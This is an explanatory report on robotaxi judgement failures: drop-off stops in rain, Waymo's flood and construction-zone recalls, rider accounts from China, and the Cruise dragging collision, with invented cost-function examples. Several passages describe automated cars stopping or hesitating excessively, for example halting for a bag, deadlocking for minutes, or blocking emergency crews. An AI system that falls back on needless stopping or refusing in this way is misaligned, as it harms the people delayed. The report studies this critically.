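Rain is the easiest of these to detect. *Leveraging weather information to improve passenger pickup and drop offs* (Pandit, Chen and Mai, 2022), a Waymo patent application, covers a situation similar to the hotel case. It lists several possible sources of weather information: windscreen wipers, wheel slip, cameras, radar, lidar, outside weather services and other cars in the fleet.

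Their system checks whether the weather at the destination exceeds a threshold, such as 5 millimetres of rain an hour. If it does, the system searches the map for nearby places with awnings, overhangs or trees, or with a quick way into the building. It then compares the cost of reaching the new place with that of reaching the original one. If the difference is small, the car goes to the new place and tells the passenger why. Otherwise, the system asks the passenger to choose. The application by Pandit and colleagues became a US patent in September 2024.

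Here rain triggers a search instead of adding a penalty for every uncovered metre. With the dry-weather totals from the hotel, the two stops differ by 15 points. The limits engineers set determine whether the car switches by itself, asks or does nothing. Pandit and colleagues expect some of these limits to begin as guesses.

They also concede that, in a downpour, passengers may prefer running to the front entrance to being stranded under an overhang farther away. The passenger wants to get indoors dry, and an awning three doors down doesn't achieve that. Penalizing the whole uncovered walk works better than searching for awnings, because it still counts the distance from the awning to the door.

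*Vehicle perception of roadside shelters* (2024), another patent application, describes how a car can recognise a suitable shelter. The car's sensors detect a roadside feature, and a machine-learning model classifies it as a shelter or not. The model then estimates the shelter's type and size, how enclosed it is and how close it is to the kerb. Finally, the system checks the shelter against the current weather, because an overhead cover is useful in rain but not in wildfire smoke, and a transparent one does little against hot sun.

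Even then, the shelter may be full of people, or someone may have taken down an awning that is still on the map. A motorway bridge keeps the rain off, but most passengers wouldn't want to get out underneath it. Engineers can add checks for lighting, crowding and cleanliness, as the application does, but each check deals only with a problem that somebody has thought of.

The last requirement is that the vehicle must be allowed to stop there. *Arranging trips for autonomous vehicles based on weather conditions* gives each stopping place a time limit based on the law or what people find socially acceptable. It also proposes updating the map based on where vehicles have been seen to stop. A hotel driveway is a difficult case because it is often private land where a vehicle may let someone out but not park. If the map omits the driveway or wrongly marks it as a no-stopping area, stop B never becomes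 a candidate, so raising the rain weight makes no difference.

The software must also decide how freely to override the passenger's request. Someone may have picked an exposed corner because a friend is waiting there, and taking them to a bus shelter instead would also be a breach. In *Updating a pick-up or drop-off location for a passenger*, the car moves the stop without asking only if the change is below a threshold, such as 30 or 50 metres. In the shelter application, the system asks the passenger before changing the stop and keeps the original point if there is no answer.

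Asking the passenger is a sensible default when the purpose is unclear. At the hotel, though, nearly everyone would want the canopy, so a passenger might reasonably wonder why they were being asked.

### What riders in China described

No documented case matches the hotel drop-off, but riders have described other stops that were roughly in the right place but worked badly for them. The most detailed accounts come from Deng and He, who interviewed 18 riders by voice call in October and November 2025, for an average of 55 minutes each. They recruited through Chinese social media and personal contacts, required a ride within the previous six months, and asked for evidence such as screenshots or trip records. Sixteen of the 18 had used Apollo Go. Their experience ranged from a single ride to more than 100.

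The researchers also took 22 rides themselves, in three cities, and kept diaries that they used to check and extend what the interviewees had said. This design is good for discovering what can go wrong, but it can't show how often. The interviewees were all aged 19 to 29, and a stop 50 metres too far on may matter much more to an older passenger or one who has difficulty walking.

Several interviewees complained about fixed pick-up and drop-off points, which some described as "invisible bus stops". A rider in Shanghai said reaching one could take a ten- or even twenty-minute walk. A rider in Wuhan said a car would drive past anyone who wasn't at the exact spot, so passengers ended up running after it. Another Wuhan rider liked the fixed points because human drivers for the ride-hailing company Didi sometimes move the meeting place at the last minute.

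The long walks are a serious inconvenience, but since the company chose the points, they aren't breaches by the car.

A rider in Chongqing said the car went about 50 metres past the pick-up point and later stopped 30 to 50 metres beyond the drop-off point. Deng and He saw similar errors on their own rides and attributed them to inaccurate localisation, meaning errors in working out positions. An inaccurate phone location, a badly placed pin or a row of parked cars is a more likely cause than an error in the car's estimate of its own position. A car that misjudged its position by 50 metres could hardly stay in its lane.

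The cause determines whether the Chongqing stops were breaches. If parked cars had filled the kerb, driving on to the next gap was sensible. If the car passed a free, legal space beside the requested point, that was probably a breach, although a small one in dry weather.

The clearest case in the study involves a rider who had used three services in Shenzhen and nearby Dongguan. One of them advertised that passengers could get in and out anywhere. The car stopped at the drop-off point the rider had chosen in the app, which was beside a 200-metre guardrail. The rider couldn't get through it and had to walk along the road with cars passing close by. The app hadn't shown the guardrail, and the rider had no way to ask the car to go a little farther.

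A planner that measures the distance to the pin would give this stop a perfect score. If the car stopped halfway along the guardrail, the passenger had to walk 100 metres on the road to reach the nearest end. A score based on the walking route would have counted that distance, and a good one would have added a large penalty for the traffic.

Although the rider got exactly what they had asked for, they chose the point from a map that didn't show the 200 metres of metal rail, which the car's sensors almost certainly detected. A taxi driver would have pointed out the rail and offered to stop at one end of it. It is unclear from the rider's account whether stopping there was legal. If it was, the car committed a breach; otherwise, the service shouldn't have offered the point the rider chose.

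This is one person's recollection, but it closely resembles Brooks's ride with another company in another country. Both cars stopped at the location specified in the app, which had been chosen without accounting for a barrier that left people walking in the road.

Recent American complaints are more often about finding the car. In MediaPost's *Never Mind Peace, Give Waymo A Chance* (2026), a columnist couldn't work out where the app was sending them. By the time they realised the Waymo was inside a car park, it had started to leave. InsideEVs' *'Completely Drove Straight Past Us'* describes a man whose Waymo passed him late at night and changed its pick-up location four times.

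Neither story alone establishes a breach. Waymo tells riders that a car will normally wait up to five minutes but may have to move on busy roads to avoid blocking traffic. If a car keeps moving for that reason, each move may be defensible even though the overall result is absurd for the person chasing it.

### The operators' reply

Operators answer complaints about where their cars stop by citing the law and safety. After two days of riding in Waymo's vans, Tech Brew (2021) reported that the vans stopped only where the law allowed it and Waymo considered it safe. They wouldn't let someone out in a fire lane, as an Uber or taxi driver might. Waymo's help pages give a longer list of obstacles, including road closures, construction, parked cars, cyclists, bus stops and red kerbs. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warns that a car may drop off a shopper in the car park instead of at the front door.

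Motional, another developer of driverless cars, argues that obeying parking rules puts it at a disadvantage. Human drivers can ignore the rules by double-parking or blocking a fire lane, but a driverless car has to circle until it finds a legal space, which may put riders off using it again. Motional wants cities to reserve kerb space in commercial districts for driverless pick-ups and drop-offs.

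The reply is sound when every better stop is illegal or already taken. A shopper who gets wet because the only space by the door is a fire lane can't fairly blame the car. A full kerb may also explain the stops in Chongqing. Motional's proposal would help in these cases by giving the planner better places to choose from, but it would also take kerb space from other people.

But the reply doesn't explain the hotel case, where stopping under the canopy was legal and safe. It is also a weak defence of the Cruise pick-up, in which the car stood in a traffic lane even though there was an empty parking space a few metres away. The stop at the guardrail may have been safe for the car, but it was dangerous for the passenger getting out. An operator that cites safety has to count the passenger's walk as part of the trip.

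Some stops depend on preferences, which operators present alongside legal limits. Waymo's *Accessibility features* explains that the setting for minimising walking makes the car pull up on the rider's side of the street, although the rider may still have to walk a little. If changing a setting can bring the car across the road, the law didn't require it to stop on the far side. The software had given more weight to something else, perhaps route length.

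Some of the patent applications treat double-parking as a drawback to be weighed against others. *Updating a pick-up or drop-off location for a passenger* gives an example in which a parked vehicle occupies the requested spot, the road is quiet and the passenger usually boards quickly. The car double-parks instead of taking a long way round to come back. Many taxi drivers would do the same, and many passengers would be grateful. But an operator that adopted this design could no longer defend a bad stop by saying that its cars always follow the parking rules. It would have to explain why its car double-parked on one street but let a passenger get wet on another.

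## Detecting a road condition without grasping what it means

A robotaxi can commit a common-sense breach even with nobody on board, when its sensors register something about the road, such as standing water or a row of cones, but the system draws the wrong conclusion about what to do. Waymo's recalls of May and June 2026, over floodwater and closed freeway construction zones, both involved this kind of error.

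### Floodwater in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). The system detected water that the car might be unable to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood carried the car into a creek, and recovering it took most of a day, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

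Waymo had reason to expect trouble. Two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Another Waymo had been caught in high water in the city about two weeks earlier, and Waymos carrying passengers had got stuck in a Phoenix storm the previous September.

Four days after the San Antonio incident, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a software recall of 3,791 vehicles, which meant formally reporting a safety defect and correcting it by changing the vehicles' software. Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads, a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop.

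Waymo's first correction, made on the day of the incident, narrowed the operational design domain but left that response unchanged. Waymo added weather restrictions and altered the cars' maps to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It could do this for the whole fleet within hours, which made it a sensible stopgap, but the restrictions work only if somebody can predict the flood. When it submitted its filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

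The weakness of this approach became clear in Atlanta a month later. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that on 20 May an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo uses those alerts to plan for floods. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo didn't answer. A weather forecast wouldn't predict such a flood, so the car would have to recognise the danger itself.

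Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo during the storm. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a stop, and after several minutes got out by itself. It then got stuck under a bridge in the right lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane passed fairly easily. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse the car out of the water two of the three times.

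The first of these stops was in a church car park, so restrictions on fast roads wouldn't have prevented it. The stop under the bridge looks most like a common-sense breach. Cars were getting through on the left, which was good evidence that the water was shallower there, and using that lane was legal. The main doubt is whether the Waymo had a chance to change lanes.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. By 25 May the suspensions had reached six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). When the Atlanta service resumed, Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that it was too soon and that companies should demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before putting their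 cars on the city's streets.

San Francisco flooded on the morning of 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but the remaining cars still had trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Edward Frazer spent an hour and a half riding in a Waymo that pulled over more than ten times on a trip across the city, and he couldn't get through to support.

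Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. The following week it paused the service in advance, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A pause reliably keeps the cars out of floodwater, but it also cancels every trip that would have stayed on dry streets.

The car on Oak Street made a different mistake from the one in San Antonio, apparently avoiding water that it could have crossed. Waymo had said in May that it was working on more software changes for flooded roads. Those changes may explain the hesitation, but a few videos from one morning can't establish that.

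### The puddle in Austin

Waymos made opposite mistakes about water during a single storm in Austin, Texas. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* describes a car that blocked traffic on North Lamar Boulevard, a busy road near the city centre, apparently because of water on the road. The Independent notes that other cars in the video drive through the puddle easily. Wilkins's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* describes another clip from the storm, in which at least two Waymos drive into a flooded stretch of road elsewhere in the city and stop in the water. Hoodline's *Robotaxis Stall in Austin Floodwaters as Cops, Feds and Lawmakers Pile On* (2026) dates the second incident to 30 April, ten days after Waymo introduced its flood restrictions.

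It may seem odd that one fleet can be both too bold and too timid, but a single decision rule can produce both errors. Here is an invented example. Suppose the planner's cost function charges 1,000 points for entering deep water, 5 points for a detour and nothing for driving through shallow water. If *p* is the probability that the water is deep, the expected cost of driving on is 1,000 × *p*. The car should therefore drive on only when

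1,000 × p < 5, or p < 0.005

The car should enter only if the chance of deep water is below 0.5%. A system that estimates the chance at 0.4% sends the car in, and one that estimates it at 0.6% sends it the long way round, although few human drivers could tell those two puddles apart.

Small errors in judging depth therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that water counts as deep above 30 centimetres, and that the errors in the system's depth estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 5 centimetres, the estimate must be about 17 centimetres or less for the chance of deep water to be below 0.5%. If the typical error is 10 centimetres, the estimate must be about 4 centimetres or less.

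| Real typical error | Typical error the system assumes | Deepest estimate at which the car drives on | Real chance of deep water at that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 17 cm | 0.5% |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 4 cm | 0.5% |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 17 cm | about 10% |

The car on North Lamar may resemble the second row. Its system measures depth badly and correctly accounts for the error, so the car won't drive through a puddle that other drivers hardly notice. The system in the third row measures depth just as badly but treats its measurements as accurate, so the car enters water that has a 10% chance of being too deep. The expected penalty is about 100 points, 20 times the penalty for the detour.

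Raising the penalty for driving into deep water would keep more cars out of floods, but it would also stop more cars at puddles. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the car would stop for any water with more than a 0.05% chance of being deep. Measuring depth more accurately is the only change in this example that reduces both kinds of error.

The car's choice also depends on the penalty for the alternative. Stopping on a fast road can lead to a rear-end collision, so engineers might reasonably assign it 50 points. If stopping were the only alternative, the car would then drive on unless the chance of deep water exceeded 5%. Something like this could explain why Waymo found its defect on faster roads, although its filing doesn't give a reason. If the formula assigned only 1 point to waiting in the lane, the car would wait whenever the chance of deep water exceeded 0.1%, regardless of the queue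 behind it.

Slowing down, as the San Antonio car did, is often a good response to uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time and makes any impact gentler. At the edge of a flood, though, it helps only if the car can still stop when the extra time isn't enough to judge the water, since deep water is dangerous even at low speed.

### Cones, closure signs and the map

Waymo's next recall came just over a month after the flood recall, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). It covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's filing with the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the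 cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it says the system failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Engineers need to improve perception if the system didn't recognise the zone, but they need to change how the planner ranks dangers if it recognised the zone and steered into it to avoid something else.

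Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as it approached a point where lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). This fits the second explanation, since merging traffic is a hazard that a planner would try to avoid. The gap between two cones can be wide enough for a car, so a cost function that treats cones only as objects to avoid hitting would rate the closed lane as empty road and a good place to escape merging traffic. But a row of cones means that drivers should stay out of both the gaps and the whole area behind them.

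The cars also need to give cones and temporary signs priority over their maps. A map shows the road as it was when someone last updated it, and people usually put out cones and signs because the road has changed since.

To see how strong this evidence is, suppose a map lists a million ramps as open, but 1,000 of them are closed on a particular night. The map is right 99.9% of the time. The car's perception system detects 950 of the closures and wrongly reports closures at 100 open ramps. Its closure reports are therefore right 950 times out of 1,050, or about 90% of the time. The map's accuracy comes almost entirely from ramps with no closure sign, so the 99.9% figure is a poor guide to a ramp where the system has detected one.

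The consequences of a mistake also favor obeying the sign. Obeying a sign that somebody forgot to take down delays the passenger by a few minutes, but a car that ignores a valid one may hit a construction worker. With the penalties from the flood example, even a 1% chance that the ramp was closed would justify a detour.

An autonomous vehicle has to work out from the arrangement of traffic cones which part of the road they close off. It shouldn't stop for every cone, because road crews also stack cones on the shoulder, and a car that braked for each stack would be a danger on a freeway.

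Unlike the first flood remedy, the construction-zone remedy changed how the cars drive. The new software improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Separately, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures before cars reach them and allowed remote assistance to do more for a car that has entered one. Waymo had stopped all freeway rides in May. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to bring freeway rides back on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

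The remedy didn't fully work. Before California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said this happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents behind the ban had caused no injuries or collisions. The June software may still have prevented many other incursions. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update, and how often they entered them.

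### Poor judgement or poor equipment?

Inadequate sensors could explain the flooding incidents more simply than a lack of common sense. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that cars generally don't carry equipment to measure a puddle's depth precisely, and that people find it hard too. Water can also scatter the laser light that lidar depends on. Similarly, maps that lacked the closures, or training data with too few closed ramps, could explain the construction-zone incidents.

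This explanation fits some of the incidents well. When Knudsen's car entered a flooded road at normal speed, its system had probably missed the water or badly underestimated it. More training examples might well have helped the cars in Phoenix, which drove past signs they didn't recognise. But if the signs were visible to their cameras, driving past them was still a breach, caused by a lack of training.

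The explanation works less well for San Antonio, where the system had already detected that the water might be impassable. A depth sensor could have removed the doubt, but a sensible driver treats uncertainty about the depth as a reason to stop. The explanation also works less well for any Bay Area car that recognised the construction zone but gave something else priority, because better perception alone wouldn't have kept that car out.

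A car can also estimate depth without a special instrument. Every ordinary car that gets through makes it less likely that the water is deep, although a pickup truck is weaker evidence because it sits higher. Maps that include the height of the road surface could help too. Still water is level, so if the road under a bridge dips 40 centimetres below the water's edge, the water there is about 40 centimetres deep. The map method fails when the water is flowing fast or has washed away the road, but it would often distinguish a puddle from a flooded underpass.

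The regulator's letter about the flooding problem describes only what the cars did. The Next Web cites the letter and calls the problem "architectural, not cosmetic", which may be true, but the letter doesn't establish it. A car that slows for water without stopping might need a completely different way of reasoning about water, or just a higher penalty for entering it.

Human drivers enter floodwater too. On the morning of the San Francisco pause, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars at another flooded junction, Barmann reports. The May storm in Atlanta left multiple vehicles submerged, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. We can't tell from these reports whether Waymos enter floodwater more or less often than people do, because nobody counted how many of either turned back. The reports do show that common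 sense doesn't reliably keep drivers out of floods. Some people misjudge the depth, and others take a risk because they badly want to get home. The car in San Antonio is harder to excuse, since its system had detected the danger and it was carrying no passengers.

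## When stopping is the wrong response

During San Francisco's November 2026 flood, a Waymo stopped on Oak Street, which kept it from stalling in deep water but blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. Engineers usually program a driving system to stop when it can't work out how to continue, and on most streets that is sensible. Stopping becomes a common-sense breach when the car is obviously causing harm that it could avoid.

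### Why engineers chose stopping

The stopped state that a car falls back on is called its minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE International defines the vocabulary of automated driving. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the car usually slows down, pulls over, stops and switches on its hazard lights.

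The term "minimal risk condition" is somewhat misleading, because the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) notes that J3016 defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. By that definition, a car stopped across the exit of a fire station with its hazard lights on could be in a minimal risk condition.

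There are still good reasons for stopping by default. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and even slowing down helps a lot, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car that slows from 40 km/h to 20 km/h loses three quarters of its energy. Stopping also requires little understanding of the scene, so a confused system can still do it. And a stop, unlike a collision, is usually reversible, since remote staff can look at the camera images and help the car on its way a minute later.

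These benefits depend on the car's surroundings. Tandon and colleagues point out that the approach assumes other road users can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. The car also needs a clear place to stop. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as a safety measure but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police officers had to move them. It is also unsafe for a car to stop in a lane when someone urgently needs to get past, or to pull over to the kerb when someone is underneath it.

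### Halting in ordinary traffic

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, was studying these stops when robotaxis were still rare. In his 2021 talk *The halting problem*, he introduced a project that used video of traffic to inform how self-driving cars are built and regulated.

Two years later, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen published a study with the same main title. Companies kept their cars' road performance secret, so the researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts from the back seat. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one scene. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops right beside them for 11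 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises for the car.

The stop became dangerous because the family reasonably took it as an offer to let them cross. Other people treat a stop as a signal, whether or not engineers intended it as one. A human driver would have driven on when waved on or, after stopping, would have waited for the family to cross.

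In a January 2024 article for The Conversation, Brown wrote that stopping was the cars' most common response to unusual situations in the team's recordings. Some of these situations were fairly ordinary, such as another driver being slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone being slightly out of place.

The videos are good evidence that cars halted for trivial reasons, but they can't show how often, since enthusiasts chose what to film and upload. They are also old for this industry, and Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. A San Francisco driver told Bindley about two Waymos that changed lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel, where she had never seen anyone change lanes.

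Some hesitation remains, though. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes filming self-driving cars at four-way junctions in the United States. The cars stop, take a very long time to decide whether to go, and sometimes set off at the same time as another car, so they stop again. Other drivers can't tell whether the self-driving car is going.

Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown and has spent long periods filming self-driving shuttle buses from on board, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode" that lets a confused vehicle stop interacting with others. She says a vehicle should accelerate quickly when people make room for it. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers some experimental support. It compared a driving model that was trained on human driving and responded to other drivers with one that always yielded and one that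 never did. Human drivers had better experiences with the responsive model and found it less stressful. Other drivers have to work out what a car that always gives way is waiting for, even though giving way may seem the most considerate thing to do.

### A bag in the road

One rider Deng and He interviewed in China, a 20-year-old who had taken eight or nine robotaxi trips, described a car that immediately turned on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road for a bag. The bag looked quite large, and the rider thought the wind might have inflated it.

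This may have been a breach. Lidar can measure an object's size but not its weight, and an inflated bag can be as big as a rock that would wreck the car. Human drivers use other clues, such as whether the object flutters or slides in a gust of wind. If the next lane was free, the car could have driven around the bag without identifying it. It could also have slowed to walking pace while its cameras got a better view. If neither option was safe, a stop of a few seconds would be easy to defend, but the longer it lasted, the harder it would be to defend.

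### How two cautious cars get stuck

The same rider was once in a robotaxi that reached a turn just as another robotaxi came from the opposite side. Both stopped, and neither moved for what the rider estimated was ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing a car ahead, meaning the rider's car had to wait for it to move. The rider supposed the other car had received the same prompt.

If the rider was right, the deadlock probably developed like this:

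1. Each car detected the other in or near the space it needed.
2. Each planner rated waiting as cheaper than driving towards another vehicle, so both cars stopped.
3. Each perception system then reported a stationary car ahead, which might set off at any moment.
4. Each planner repeated its calculation with the same information and got the same answer.

Waiting makes sense for either car if the other is likely to go. It fails when both cars follow the same rule, because each waits for the other to go.

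A simple invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every 15 seconds each car either edges forward or waits. If exactly one goes, the standoff is over. If both go, both brake and they have to try again. When the two cars go with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that a given round ends the standoff is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

| Who meets | Chance that each one goes | Chance of ending the standoff per round | Average wait |
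|---|---|---|---|
| Two cautious robotaxis | 1% and 1% | about 2% | about 13 minutes |
| A cautious robotaxi and a human driver | 1% and 50% | 50% | 30 seconds |
| Two bold robotaxis | 99% and 99% | about 2% | about 13 minutes |

A cautious robotaxi does fine with a human driver, who soon gets tired of waiting and goes. A company could therefore test its cars among human drivers for a long time without discovering the problem, which would become more common as its fleet grew. Making every car bolder doesn't help, because two bold robotaxis keep starting together and braking, much like the cars Brown filmed at four-way junctions.

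The two cars need a way to behave differently from each other. A fixed priority would work, such as letting the first car to arrive go first, and so would making each car wait a random length of time. If the cars belonged to the same company, its computers could tell one of them to go. On a turn too narrow for the cars to pass each other, one would also have to reverse.

Stopping for a few seconds at the turn was reasonable. Staying there for ten minutes was a breach, assuming one of the cars had room to pass or back up, or could have reached remote staff. The systems had recorded how long they had been waiting, and nobody on board would have expected another minute of waiting to help.

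A standoff between Waymos in San Francisco in December 2025 looked similar, but its cause was a collision, which gives a car a much better reason to stay where it is. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, describes a video in which a Waymo heading uphill has slightly collided with another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both have stopped and are blocking a third.

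### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic was blocking her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

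Koopman reconstructed what happened next, using an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The times in this table are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the system doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
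| −2.0 | The robotaxi's system loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its system wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

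The robotaxi might have avoided hitting the pedestrian. It accelerated from about 9 km/h to 22 km/h while she was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Braking as soon as she came back into the lane would still have prevented the impact, although a human driver could hardly have reacted that fast.

The car was right to stop after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged the woman, a harm that a sensible driver would certainly have avoided. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact to reach a minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres. It ended early only because the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the system detected as a fault in the car's motion. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already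 dragging her by then.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to clear the lane immediately in response to months of criticism for blocking traffic. This is conjecture, since the published investigation is partly redacted and gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. If it is correct, an attempt to keep cars from stopping in the wrong place made this collision much worse.

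The system had most of the information it needed to remain stopped. It had tracked a woman a few metres away and had a camera image of the Nissan hitting her. It then detected something unidentified in its path, which Cruise had programmed it to treat as a possible pedestrian, and registered an impact. Nothing in the sensor data showed her getting up and leaving. The system did not infer that she was probably under the car or right next to it, and that the car therefore mustn't move.

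Brown calls the underlying ability a sense of object persistence. Drivers who lose sight of a person they have just hit know that the person hasn't disappeared. The Cruise system behaved as if she was gone once it lost track of her.

Failing to detect someone is good evidence that they aren't there only if the sensors would normally have detected them. Suppose there is a 90% chance, judging from the events so far, that a person is under the car. The sensors detect someone in that position only 10% of the time and never give a false alarm. If they detect nobody, the chance that the person is there falls only slightly:

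(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

If the same person might instead be standing in the open road, where the sensors detect people 99% of the time, detecting nobody would lower the chance that someone is there to about 8%. A system therefore has to account for where its sensors are weak. These percentages are invented, but the car's own body did hide much of the woman from the lidar. Better recognition could also have helped, since her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

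The investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who might be underneath. Koopman also warns readers to assume that the investigation presents the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. That makes its account of the dragging more credible, because even this account is so damaging to the company.

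### A wrong stop or a wrong move?

The Cruise collision is a good argument for stopping and staying stopped, because a car that wrongly moves can maim someone within seconds, while staying put by mistake usually just delays other people.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency responders counted at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and that the fire department's count later reached 74. None of these incidents was definitively shown to have harmed a person. By contrast, a passenger was injured in August 2023 when a robotaxi wrongly kept moving. It entered a junction on a green light, failed to yield to a fire engine with its lights and siren on, and collided with it.

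The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because harm from delay is hard to prove. If an ambulance arrives two minutes late and the patient dies, doctors may be unable to say whether the delay mattered. Koopman and Widen argue that a car that stops to reduce its own risk of crashing can increase the risk to society by holding up emergency vehicles. That risk isn't evenly spread. Eleven of the fire department's 74 incidents happened in or around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district that is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews.

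Whether a car should stop depends on who it would delay. Suppose its planner assigns a penalty of 100,000 points for injuring someone and 50 points for blocking a quiet street for a minute. On that street, the car should stop if the chance that moving would injure someone is above 0.05%. With an ambulance behind the car, the penalty for a minute's delay might be 20,000 points, which raises the threshold to 20%. If the chance of injury is 1%, the car should wait on the quiet street but get out of the ambulance's way, which a fallback that always stops would fail to do.

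The penalty for stopping should also grow with the length of the stop. Stopping in a traffic lane for ten seconds is often harmless, even if the obstacle was only a plastic bag, but stopping for ten minutes rarely is.

### Emergency scenes

The assumptions behind stopping are even less reliable at an emergency scene than on an ordinary street. Crews need the road immediately, there may be no clear kerb to pull over to, and a police officer's gestures override the lights and lane markings. Simply programming the car to be less cautious would be dangerous, because there are also people on foot, hoses and sometimes fallen power lines.

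Tandon and colleagues describe a 2026 case in Austin in which a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that left 3 people dead and 14 in hospital. The car obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to the scene, and first responders had to steer it away by hand.

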